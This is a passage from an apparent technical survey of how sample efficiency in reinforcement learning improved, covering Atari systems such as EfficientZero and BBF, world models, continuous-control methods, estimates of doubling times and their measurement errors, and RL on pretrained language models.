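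EfficientZero beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games. Its score of 1,432% in *Breakout* raised its mean a lot, and without that game the mean would be about 145%. In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scored 0.1%.

### Resets and Bigger, Better, Faster

EfficientZero showed that search could work well with little data. Methods without a learned model improved instead by making many more training updates per environment step.

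Beyond some point, more updates per step had usually stopped helping, because networks overfit their earliest experience and then learn poorly from what comes later. In 2022 Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting the last layers of the network to random weights at regular intervals. The replay buffer stays intact, so the network can quickly relearn from all the experience collected so far, without its early overfitting. SR-SPR added such resets to SPR and also moved the earlier, image-processing layers 20% of the way towards random weights. This allowed its replay ratio to rise to 16 without harming performance.

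Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, used SR-SPR as the starting point for BBF. They made several changes:

- **A larger network.** BBF replaces DQN's three-layer image network with a 15-layer one, and makes each layer four times as wide as in the standard version.
- **A replay ratio of 8.** With batches of 32, the average transition is used in 256 updates, compared with eight for DQN.
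- **Stronger resets.** Every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play, BBF moves the image-processing layers 50% of the way towards random weights and resets the later layers completely.
- **A shrinking n-step return.** After each reset, the number of real rewards in the target falls from 10 to 3 over 10,000 updates. Long returns make learning faster but less accurate in the end, so BBF uses them only while the network is catching up.
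- **A growing discount factor.** Over the same 10,000 updates, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997. A reward 100 steps away counts for 5% of its value at first and 74% later.
- **Weight decay.** A steady pull of the weights towards zero limits overfitting. It helps more at higher replay ratios.

BBF also drops Rainbow's noisy networks, which had no significant effect on scores but made each pass through the network take 2.5 times as much computation. It keeps a target network, which several earlier low-data systems had left out. Removing the target network seriously hurt performance when the main network was large.

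The added width helped only in combination with the other changes. SR-SPR did best at one or two times the standard width, and its performance collapsed as the network grew further. BBF kept improving up to four times the standard width and did about as well at eight. Feigenbaum and colleagues' widened network, which did worse than BBF, was 20 times the standard width.

BBF's interquartile mean was 1.045, slightly above the human level of 1. Its mean of 225% was higher than EfficientZero's, but its median of 92% was lower, so neither is clearly better. BBF's main advantage was cost. Schwarzer and colleagues give the hardware that each system needed for one game:

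| System | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | Half of an A100 GPU for 10 hours | 5 |
| SR-SPR, replay ratio 16 | A quarter of an A100 for 24 hours | 6 |
| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs and 512 CPU cores for 8.5 hours | 34 |
| IRIS | Half of an A100 for a week | 84 |

The paper also reports that BBF trains in about six hours on a single GPU. Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that EfficientZero takes at least four times as long, though the exact ratios are uncertain because the GPU types differed.

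### World models without search

IRIS, the most compute-intensive system in that table, is one of several that returned to SimPLe's approach of practising in a learned simulation. IRIS turns each screen into a short sequence of tokens and trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the tokens of the next screen. DIAMOND (2024) generates the next screen with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to preserve small details such as the ball in *Breakout*. It achieved an interquartile mean of 0.641, compared with 0.487 for DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model system, but it takes far longer to train. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports training times per game of 145 to 150 hours for DIAMOND and 4 to 4.5 hours for DreamerV3 on the same type of GPU.

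*M³* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system now called Simulus, which raised the figure to 0.990. Its policy earns a bonus in the simulation for reaching situations where four copies of the model's prediction layer disagree, since the model predicts these least reliably. The system then reaches such situations in the real game and collects the data the model needs. It also trains the model more often on the examples the model predicts worst.

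The novelty bonus in Simulus helped even where rewards were plentiful, although novelty bonuses had done little for Rainbow on most Atari games. Simulus uses its bonus for a different purpose, to improve its model. Cohen and colleagues measured the bonus's effect on only eight Atari games, which they picked because Simulus had improved on them, so the average benefit is probably smaller.

*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduced a common error in these simulations, in which objects vanish, multiply or turn into something else. Most of what appears on a new screen was already on the previous one, so for each part of the new screen, their method, ITC, either copies a token from the old screen or generates a new one. It can copy each old token only once. Adding ITC to Simulus raised the interquartile mean from 0.990 to 1.092.

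On Craftax-classic, a survival game with randomly generated worlds, ITC earned 72.5% of the possible reward after a million steps, compared with 65.0% for human experts, though the experts completed a wider range of tasks. A better way of encoding positions accounted for most of the improvement over the earlier system, raising the result from 68.6% to 71.9%. The copying step added the last 0.6 points and increased training time by only 2.8%.

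### The best results to date

ITC's 1.092 is the highest of the interquartile means given here, but it may not be the record. Kim and colleagues did not compare ITC with BBF or EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor to EfficientZero. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2 as the best system on Atari 100k, but excludes it and BBF from its comparison because they use techniques the paper did not set out to test. For a similar reason, Cohen and colleagues exclude systems that plan. Such exclusions are sensible for studying one component, but they make the overall leader hard to identify.

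Two later papers build on the DQN family. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher interquartile mean and median than BBF. Feigenbaum and colleagues tested their ensemble of five BBF networks only at a replay ratio of 2, so its best possible score is unknown.

EfficientZero had already reached an interquartile mean of at least 1 in 2021, so this measure has risen slowly since. One analyst predicted in 2021 that others would soon overtake EfficientZero, improving sample efficiency by at least 25% early in a window of six to 24 months and by at least 100% towards its end. Just over a year later, EfficientZero still held the record, and the analyst graded the prediction wrong. BBF appeared within the 24 months and roughly matched EfficientZero's score with less computation, but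 it did not double EfficientZero's sample efficiency.

The same analyst had pointed out that progress on this benchmark could not continue at its earlier pace for long. Another 500-fold reduction would leave a system less than 15 seconds to learn each game, which is too short to see most of the rules in action. Systems can still improve on individual games. Simulus beat the tester on only 13 of the 26 games, and when BBF appeared, no system had beaten the tester on all of them with only about two hours of play.

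### Continuous control after SAC

Research on simulated robots progressed similarly. SAC already reused its data heavily, and researchers designed its successors to learn even more from the same data.

MBPO (model-based policy optimisation, 2019) trains several networks to predict the robot's next state. It picks real states from the replay buffer, simulates a few steps onward from each, and trains SAC on the results. The simulations are short because errors accumulate. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being accurate, a five-step simulation has a 77% chance of being accurate throughout, and a 50-step one only 8%. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 environment steps as SAC did after 3 million.

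REDQ (randomised ensembled double Q-learning, 2021) achieved similar sample efficiency without a model. It makes 20 updates per step, which would normally cause severe overestimates. To prevent them, it trains ten critics and computes each target from the lower estimate of a randomly chosen pair. DroQ, from later the same year, needs only two critics and much less computation. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and layer normalisation, which keeps the network's internal signals at a steady scale.

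Dreamer (2019) compresses camera images into an internal state, learns a model of how that state changes, and trains its policy entirely on sequences predicted by this model. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari. TD-MPC2 (2023) also learns a compressed model, but doesn't train it to reconstruct images. Before each action, it simulates many short action sequences and compares them by their predicted rewards plus the estimated value of their final states.

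BRO and SimBa (both 2024) achieved large gains mainly through better network design. BRO enlarges SAC's critics and stabilises them with layer normalisation, weight decay and resets, much as BBF does on Atari. SimBa normalises the inputs and adds connections that let signals bypass some layers. Its network can be used in SAC without changing the learning rule. In both Atari and continuous control, larger networks became useful for low-data learning once researchers found ways to stop them from overfitting or becoming unstable.

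Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on three simple control tasks with 100,000 steps each. Most of the systems saw only images, but one version of SAC received the exact positions and speeds.

| Task | SAC, images | Dreamer | MuZero | EfficientZero | SAC, exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 419 | 326 | 219 | 813 | 835 |
| Reach a target | 145 | 314 | 493 | 952 | 746 |
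| Catch a ball in a cup | 312 | 246 | 542 | 942 | 746 |

EfficientZero roughly matched the better-informed SAC on the first task and beat it on the other two. But its search required limiting each motor to five levels of force. The number of possible actions then grows from 25 for a robot with two motors to 15,625 for one with six, so Ye and colleagues chose tasks with few motors. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous actions and outperformed DreamerV3 by a wide margin in several domains, with 50,000 to 200,000 steps per task.

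### How much came from extra computation

Many of these methods save samples by making more updates per step. In 2025 Rybkin and colleagues measured this exchange for SAC, BRO and similar methods. They found that the number of samples D needed to reach a given score falls predictably as the replay ratio σ rises:

D(σ) = D_min + (β/σ)^α

D_min is a floor that no amount of reuse can lower, and β and α are constants that depend on the task. Suppose D_min is 100,000 steps, β is 200,000 and α is 1.

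| Replay ratio | Steps needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 8 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |

Doubling the replay ratio from 1 to 2 reduces the samples needed by a third and requires a third more updates. Raising it from 2 to 8 saves another 75,000 steps but takes 600,000 more updates. Rybkin and colleagues also found that higher replay ratios need smaller batches and lower learning rates, so a test that raises the ratio alone can underestimate the benefit of reuse.

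BBF makes 32 times as many updates per step as DQN, but it takes so few steps that it makes only 800,000 updates in total, compared with DQN's 12.5 million. Each update of BBF's larger network takes more computation, so total computation falls by a smaller factor than the number of updates.

Comparing BBF with SR-SPR helps separate the effect of reusing data from that of better methods. BBF's interquartile mean was about 0.45 higher than SR-SPR's at every replay ratio that Schwarzer and colleagues tested. Combining Feigenbaum and colleagues' result with the original, raising BBF's replay ratio from 2 to 8 increased its score from about 0.84 to 1.045. On these figures, extra updates account for roughly a third of the difference between SR-SPR at a ratio of 2 and BBF at a ratio of 8, and BBF's design, including its larger network, accounts for the rest. Even at nearly equal total computation,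 BBF scored about twice as high as SR-SPR, so most of that advance did not come from using more computation in place of samples.

Feigenbaum and colleagues' ensemble gained only 0.12 for about eight times the computation, while the higher replay ratio gained about 0.2 for four times as many updates. The ensemble needs so much computation because each of its five networks uses value estimates from all five, which makes 25 estimates where BBF makes one. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to benefit from a higher replay ratio too, so the two methods could still work together.

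Reusing data too much can also lower scores. Chen and colleagues tried replay ratios from 1 to 8 on four Atari games. Scores on *Bank Heist* kept rising with the ratio, while *Alien* and *Amidar* benefited from a moderate ratio such as 4 and *Breakout* did best at a low ratio. At higher ratios, a few of the network's weights grew far larger than the rest, which can make the network less able to learn from new data.

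They also describe a feedback loop that repeated updates can cause. Suppose the system earns a reward r for moving left. The update raises the estimated value of moving left on both the current screen and the next one, because the two look almost the same. The next target then includes this inflated value. If the system replays the same transition enough times, the estimate can approach r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a single reward of 1 when γ is 0.99. Preventing this clearly helped on *Alien*, where rewards are frequent. On the other three games it made little difference or slightly lowered the score, perhaps because some inflation strengthens a weak signal.

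### Whether the rankings hold with more data

Korkmaz argues that much of the low-data research rests on the mistaken assumption that the best methods for 200 million frames are also the right ones to beat at 100,000 steps. Researchers therefore compared new systems with descendants of Rainbow and left out simpler methods that might have done better.

The theoretical part of the argument concerns regret, the total reward a system loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. For a simple class of value functions with d adjustable weights, the lowest regret any method can guarantee grows roughly as

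d√K + √d · I · K

The quantity I measures how badly the function fits even with unlimited data. The first term is the regret from learning the weights, and the second is the regret from a poor fit. After 10,000 episodes, a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1 has a regret of about 4,200, while a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001 has about 10,100. After a million episodes, the small model's regret is about 326,000 and the large one's is about 110,000, so the ranking has reversed. The theorem shows that such reversals can happen in specially constructed environments, but not how often they happen with neural networks on Atari.

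Korkmaz ran seven older algorithms on Atari with both large and small amounts of data. The methods that predict a whole distribution of rewards, including C51, lead after 200 million frames. With 100,000 steps, however, the plain duelling network had a median score of 23%, compared with 9% for C51 and 5% for IQN, a later distributional method. But its mean score was 29%, slightly below Double DQN's 32% and C51's 31%. All seven algorithms used settings that DrQ's developers had chosen for a duelling network, so the others might improve with settings of their own.

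Some newer systems keep their advantage as data increases. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF, SR-SPR and SPR for a million steps, ten times the usual limit, at a replay ratio of 2. SR-SPR's lead over SPR disappeared, which is consistent with Korkmaz's argument, but BBF stayed well ahead of both. It passed DQN's final score before 200,000 steps and by a million matched Rainbow's score at 20 million. DreamerV3 also does well at both scales. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports an interquartile mean of 0.54 for DreamerV3 at 100,000 steps, against 0.35 for an improved Rainbow. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports 1.46 for DreamerV3 and 0.61 for Rainbow at 2.5 million steps.

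A few of EfficientZero's components matter less with more data. Ye and colleagues found that the value prefix helps mainly early in training and that the off-policy correction becomes unnecessary, while the consistency loss still speeds up learning considerably.

Korkmaz also criticises the choice of games. SimPLe's developers picked the 26 games partly because SimPLe or Rainbow could make progress on them, so later systems may owe some of their success to an easy selection. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 other Atari games, set to sometimes repeat the previous action. These games were much harder for BBF, but also harder for DQN, and on both sets BBF roughly matched the results DQN got from 500 times as much play. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more on the new games than on the original 26, which is good evidence against overfitting to the benchmark.

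As with Rainbow, comparing BBF with DQN's full run overstates the gain in sample efficiency. Schwarzer and colleagues also report that BBF scored about the same across 55 games after two hours of play as DQN did after 256 hours, a factor of 128. For reaching human-level performance on the original 26 games, they report that BBF was five times as sample-efficient as SR-SPR and at least 16 times as sample-efficient as a group of older methods that includes DQN and Rainbow.

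## How fast sample efficiency improved in games and control

BBF matched DQN's Atari scores with 128 times less play when compared with an early point in DQN's training, and 500 times less when compared with the end. Calculating a rate of improvement requires a fixed score, the number of samples each system took to reach it, and the date of each result. Dorner collected these data for Atari and simulated robots from papers published up to August 2020.

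### Dorner's method

Dorner used published results instead of running new experiments. Most papers include a training curve, which plots a system's score against the number of samples it has used, and Dorner read from each curve how many samples the system needed to first reach a chosen score. To find the papers, Dorner started with known results and the top search results citing each benchmark, then followed their comparisons to other papers until no new ones turned up.

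The study covers three kinds of task. On Atari, the target is the median human-normalised score across 57 games achieved by DQN or one of three successors. In state-based control, the system receives the exact positions and speeds of a simulated robot, while in pixel-based control it receives only images.

For each paper's date, Dorner recorded the fewest samples any system had needed so far, then fitted an exponential curve to these values. A paper that sets no new record still adds a point, so a long wait between records lengthens the estimated doubling time. Suppose the best system needs 80 million frames at first and 20 million a year later, and one paper in each of the next two years brings no improvement. The two records alone give a doubling time of six months, but a fit to all four points gives 20 months.

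| Task type | Targets | Range of doubling times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, median of 57 games | 4 scores | 10–18 months | 13 months |
| State-based control | 5 robots, 2 scores each | 5–24 months | 11 months |
| Pixel-based control | 4 tasks, 3 scores each | 4–9 months | 5 months |

The rate of progress can depend as much on the target score as on the task. For a simulated one-legged hopper, sample efficiency has a doubling time of 24 months at a score of 1,000 and eight months at 3,000. Progress is faster at the higher score for all five simulated robots, perhaps because the first systems to reach a difficult target use samples inefficiently, which leaves more room for improvement. On Atari, however, the two harder targets have the longer doubling times.

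The pixel-based figures are the least reliable. The benchmark dates only from 2018, and many of the papers that used it aimed to save samples. Learning from images also started far behind learning from exact positions, and much of that gap closed quickly once researchers added training tasks that teach the network to interpret images.

These rates apply to the samples needed for a fixed score, not to the growth in record Atari scores. Dorner estimates that roughly half of that growth came from training on more samples.

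### A check against later systems

EfficientZero appeared in November 2021, after Dorner's data ends, so it offers a separate check. It came close to the scores DQN had achieved in February 2015, 81 months earlier, with 500 times less play. Dividing the number of months by the base-2 logarithm of the reduction gives the doubling time:

81 / log₂(500) = 81 / 8.97 ≈ 9 months

Some of that reduction came from retuning. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that a simple change to DQN-type methods achieved the same results on games such as *Pong* and *Hero* with 5% to 10% of the usual data. Dorner reports that retuned versions of Rainbow needed less than a tenth of the samples to reach the same median score, mainly because they updated the network more often per sample. If retuning accounts for a factor of 10, the remaining factor of 50 came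 from other advances, and the doubling time becomes 81 months divided by 5.64 doublings, or about 14 months.

Both figures are rough. EfficientZero's developers tested it on the 26 games of Atari 100k, a relatively easy subset of the full 57. The calculation also ends at a breakthrough, which makes the average rate look faster than it would have a month earlier. Retuning and EfficientZero both involve training heavily on each sample, so their gains overlap and may not simply multiply. The tenfold figure for retuning comes from Rainbow at low scores, and nobody has shown that retuning would have reduced the data DQN needed to reach its final score by as much.

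Other pairs of systems avoid some of these problems. BBF (May 2023) has results on 55 games, and Rainbow (October 2017) is a stronger starting point than DQN.

| Comparison | Reduction in samples | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's full run to Rainbow | 29-fold | 32 | 7 months |
| DQN's full run to EfficientZero | 500-fold | 81 | 9 months |
| The same, without a factor of 10 for retuning | 50-fold | 81 | 14 months |
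| DQN's full run to BBF | 500-fold | 99 | 11 months |
| DQN after 256 hours of play to BBF | 128-fold | 99 | 14 months |
| Rainbow at 20 million steps to BBF at 1 million | 20-fold | 67 | 16 months |

The fastest rates all use DQN's full 926-hour run as the baseline, which inflates the gain because DQN probably improved little after the first 256 hours. The comparisons that leave out either those later hours or the retuning give 14 to 16 months, which is within Dorner's range. Nine months is therefore better treated as a fast estimate for Atari than as a typical one.

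Dorner's own Atari figures need no tenfold correction, because the series behind them consists mainly of DQN and its descendants with their ordinary settings and includes none of the retuned low-data systems.

### Progress measured in computation

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it takes to train an image-recognition network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet could reach that accuracy with 44 times less computation, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. The computation needed to reach the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, halved every 17 months.

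EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass. Each pass reuses the same images, so needing fewer passes is closer to making fewer updates in RL than to improving sample efficiency by playing fewer games.

Tuning affected these measurements too. Hernandez and Brown found that lowering the learning rate more smoothly often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on its final accuracy. They also noted that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Over seven years, that difference adds less than two months to the doubling time, whereas a tenfold error in the Atari comparison adds more than five months.

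Later estimates mostly show faster progress but are very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a doubling time of nine months for image recognition, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 25 months. Its method also captures improvements in the low-level software that runs networks on graphics processors, which Hernandez and Brown's method may miss.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the efficiency of language-model pretraining rose 2.1-fold a year, doubling every 11 months, whereas an earlier study found that it doubled every eight months. On a logarithmic scale, about 88% of the gain came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The rate therefore partly reflects growing computing budgets, and someone training small models would have seen much less progress.

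*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers a 3.5-fold yearly gain, or a doubling about every seven months, from the length of tasks that language models can complete. This estimate includes improvements in post-training, but it relies on only two model families to establish how much extra computation helps.

Surveys of this literature give wide ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a yearly gain of two to six times, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60 times. Together, these imply doubling times of two to 12 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates, one of which is for the computation needed to run a trained model rather than train it, and gets a doubling time of about nine months, with a range of four to 20 months.

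Dorner's rates for Atari and state-based control are similar to these but support them only weakly, because the ranges are wide enough to fit almost any plausible figure and because total computation can rise even as the number of samples needed falls. For example, Dorner cites a retuned Rainbow that used 32 times as much computation per sample. If it needed a tenth of the samples, its total computation roughly tripled.

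### Errors in the measured rate

Noise in the training curves tends to make progress look too fast, because a lucky fluctuation can push a score past the target early. Dorner tracks the best result so far, so unlucky results don't offset lucky ones. Suppose ten systems are equally good, but each measurement has a random error of about 20%. The best of the ten will typically appear to need about 30% fewer samples than it really does, and an observer would see a series of records without any real progress. An early outlier has the opposite effect, since it can hide real improvements for years.

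Training only a few times on each game makes the median score noisier and, as Agarwal and colleagues found, also biases it. For SPR, using five runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 advantage over a version of DrQ. The size and direction of this bias vary between algorithms, so it can make progress look faster or slower than it was.

Inconsistent scoring is more likely to exaggerate progress. One low-data Atari system, CURL, appeared to beat Data-Efficient Rainbow, but its reported results used the best score during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored Data-Efficient Rainbow the same way, it did far better than CURL.

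The same study casts doubt on the very short doubling times in pixel-based control. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined nine systems on six tasks and found that most did not reliably outperform the systems they were supposed to have improved on. Seven of the nine are in Dorner's data, so some of its records for pixel-based control may be due to chance, although the large early gains probably are not.

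Changing incentives also make the rate of improvement look too fast. DQN's developers wanted high final scores and had little reason to economise on simulated play, while many later researchers tuned their systems to save samples. Even among systems trained on the traditional 200 million frames, some of the early progress came from better settings. Agarwal and colleagues found that DQN with a newer optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes) matched C51's score within the margin of error. Dorner points out that if changing incentives had a large effect, the earliest systems should have needed far more samples than the fitted trend predicts, and they mostly did not. But a steady shift in priorities would make the whole trend steeper without creating such a gap.

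Dorner chose popular benchmarks because they have the most published curves. Researchers tend to stay with problems where they are making progress, so progress on these benchmarks was probably faster than on tasks in general. Kapturowski and colleagues make a related criticism of Atari 100k, whose small budget encourages work on games that need little exploration. Dorner also expects slower progress when a system must learn from a fixed set of recordings, because better exploration cannot help.

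Published sample counts usually cover only the final training run. Developers also use samples to choose settings and test ideas that fail, so building a working system takes more samples than the published count. This biases the estimated rate of improvement only if the ratio of total to published samples changes over time. As a hypothetical example, if DQN's developers used ten times as many samples as the final run and EfficientZero's used 40 times as many, the 500-fold reduction would shrink to 125-fold and the doubling time would rise from nine months to almost 12. Few papers report the real multiples. Published progress would look too fast if later work involved more tuning, and too slow if later work reused settings from earlier work.

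Two omissions make progress look too slow. First, Dorner could not find suitable training curves for MuZero, whose sample-efficient version did very well at 200 million frames. Leaving out a strong late result would make the estimated doubling time too long, although Dorner writes that the omission could make it too short. Second, the method starts counting only when some system first reaches the target, so no trend line includes the gain from making a task possible at all. For example, Hernandez and Brown suggest that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go at the same level.

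### Stagnation and the limits of extrapolation

A trend fitted to data that ends soon after a burst of progress overstates the rate of improvement, and progress on Atari has had long pauses. In Dorner's data, the sample-efficiency record for reaching DQN's score dates from 2018. Dorner also fitted a trend to the record as it stood on each day, including days without a new paper. Moving the end date of that fit from November 2019 to August 2020, a period with no new record, raised the estimated doubling time from 10.4 to 12.2 months.

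The record for reaching C51's score changed only once in three years. The estimated doubling time is 1.2 months if one counts only the dates of new records, 18 months with Dorner's main method, and 43 months if one uses the record on each day up to August 2020. With so few records, the estimate depends almost entirely on how one treats the time without a new record.

Progress has slowed again since 2021. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues were still improving on BBF, a system from three and a half years earlier. If the best current system needs half as much play as EfficientZero to match DQN, sample efficiency would have doubled every 14 months on average since February 2015, even without correcting for retuning.

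An exponential trend in samples must also end, because no system can learn from less than one sample. Dorner calculates that, at the measured rate, within six and a half years a simulated walker would learn to score 400 out of 1,000 from a single sample. On Atari, a nine-month doubling time would cut EfficientZero's two hours of play per game to less than 15 seconds by August 2028. This limit does not bias measurements of past progress, but it means that a simple extrapolation overstates future progress, especially on tasks that systems already learn from little data.

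Efficiency trends can last much longer when the problems leave more room for improvement. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 practical optimisation problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with the hardware held constant. The head of one of the software companies designed the benchmark and had an interest in showing large gains. But the problems also varied widely in difficulty, which Hernandez and Brown think partly explains the steady progress. A single Atari score leaves no harder problems to work on once a system can reach it in two hours.

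## 2022–2026: Starting from a pretrained language model instead of from scratch

A pretrained language model can already solve some of its practice problems when RL begins, whereas the Atari systems started with random weights. AlphaGo and AlphaStar also got a head start by imitating human games, but every language model has one.

RL became a standard stage of language-model training in 2022, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make its models follow instructions. People compared pairs of responses, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and RL trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) shifted attention to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems with checkable answers. Both models reason at length before they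 answer, and Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, link this kind of training to behaviours such as self-reflection. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

DeepSeek trained one version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the model generated 5.3 million responses in that run (10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question).

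### How the starting success rate affects the samples needed

If a model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first reward. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so the number of groups with at least one success matters too.

| Starting success rate | Average attempts to first success | Groups of 16 with a success | Attempts needed for 35 such groups |
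|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 81% | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 35,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.0016% | 35 million |

If DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero only on problems that the model initially solved about once in a million attempts, the model would have succeeded about five times in the whole run, unless those few successes raised its success rate.

The figure of 35 groups comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a different tool works. They varied how often the training games showed a player switching tools in time, which controlled how likely each model was to switch before RL began. Half of the RL runs learned to switch when the expected number of groups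 with a successful switch, based on the starting model's switching rate, was about 35 over the whole run. One run in ten learned it when the expected number was 10, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

Each run normally had 102,400 attempts. With that many, none of 90 runs learned to switch when switching appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer of the relevant decisions in the training games. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when given four or eight times as many attempts.

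With the same number of attempts, small groups worked better. Nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. Repeating problems also helped. With the number of groups held constant, six of ten runs succeeded when the model saw each problem once, and all ten did when it saw each problem 32 times.

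The threshold would probably differ for a large model. These models had at most 85 million parameters, and lowering the learning rate alone doubled or tripled the number of groups they needed.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found a similar dependence in larger models, which they rewarded for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation 3.5% of the time before training and reached 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it before training and never learned it, so model size was not the only obstacle.

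Partial credit can help when a model's starting success rate is low. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for getting close to the quotation, its success rate rose to nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its success rate started at 3.9% and rose to 10% when they rewarded only the right answer, but to 92% when they also rewarded five intermediate steps. They already had the solution when they chose those steps, and doing the same for thousands of problems would be hard. For programming, where tests provide partial credit automatically, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, then rewarded only those that passed every test.

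Partial credit doesn't always work. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried several methods, some with denser rewards, on a graph-search task that the model had never solved. All of them failed, but adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked. Salimans and Chen's method for *Montezuma's Revenge* also used easier versions of the task, starting near the end of a recorded game and gradually moving the start back.

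The value of a first success also depends on how well the learning generalizes. In the puzzle experiments, most runs that learned to switch for one kind of obstacle learned it for all nine. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that a language model generalized much less on hard problems. Training raised its solve rate from 10% to 28% on 60 problems that it had occasionally solved, but didn't improve it on the others. If each hard problem needs its own first success, the effort shown in the table is needed separately for each one.

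### What prior knowledge is worth in games

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a game by preventing them from using some of it. They built a platform game with a key, a door, ladders and enemies, then changed its graphics without changing its layout or solution. Each version had 120 players, who knew the controls but not the goal.

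Players finished in 1.8 minutes on average with ordinary graphics, 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects, and 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks also hid where the objects were. The average rose to 20 minutes, and the number of deaths from 3 to 40, when all these visual cues were masked, including the resemblance between one ladder and another. Many players gave up on this last version, so the true slowdown was probably larger.

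Dubey and colleagues also tested an RL agent on a simpler game. The agent took about 4 million actions whether the graphics were familiar or not, while people took about 3,000 with familiar graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar graphics reduced the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The remaining gap doesn't measure learning ability alone, because people still knew about gravity, arrow keys and the usual aims of a game.

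In Minecraft, agents needed prior knowledge to learn at all. To collect a log from a tree, a player must hold down the attack button for about three seconds, or 60 consecutive actions. A random policy that attacks half the time has a (1/2)⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in 10¹⁸. At three seconds per attempt, the first success would take around 110 billion years.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, avoided this by first training a network, the policy, to imitate people. Online videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the team trained a second network to infer them from the images, using about 2,000 hours of play with the keys recorded. They used the second network to label 70,000 hours of video, then trained the policy on the result. RL then rewarded the policy for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that usually takes a skilled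 person more than 20 minutes to make.

RL from random weights earned almost no reward. Starting from the imitation policy, RL got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces, but the policy never learned to smelt the iron, probably because it tried too rarely. After extra imitation of videos about the early game, RL produced a policy that made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for human players. This RL run still took 1.3 million episodes, or about 14 billion frames, nearly three times as many as the pretraining videos contained. Baker and colleagues also penalised the policy for drifting from its starting behaviour, because without the penalty it forgot later skills while practising earlier ones.

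In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues used older Atari agents to train new ones. They took a DQN agent trained for 200 million frames and trained it for another 20 million with a newer optimiser. It matched an agent trained from scratch with that optimiser for 400 million frames. The additional training took a twentieth as many frames, or just over half as many if the original 200 million are counted. A stronger learner gained less from the head start. A modern version of Rainbow that began with DQN's knowledge needed 50 million frames to nearly match its results from 100 million frames without it.

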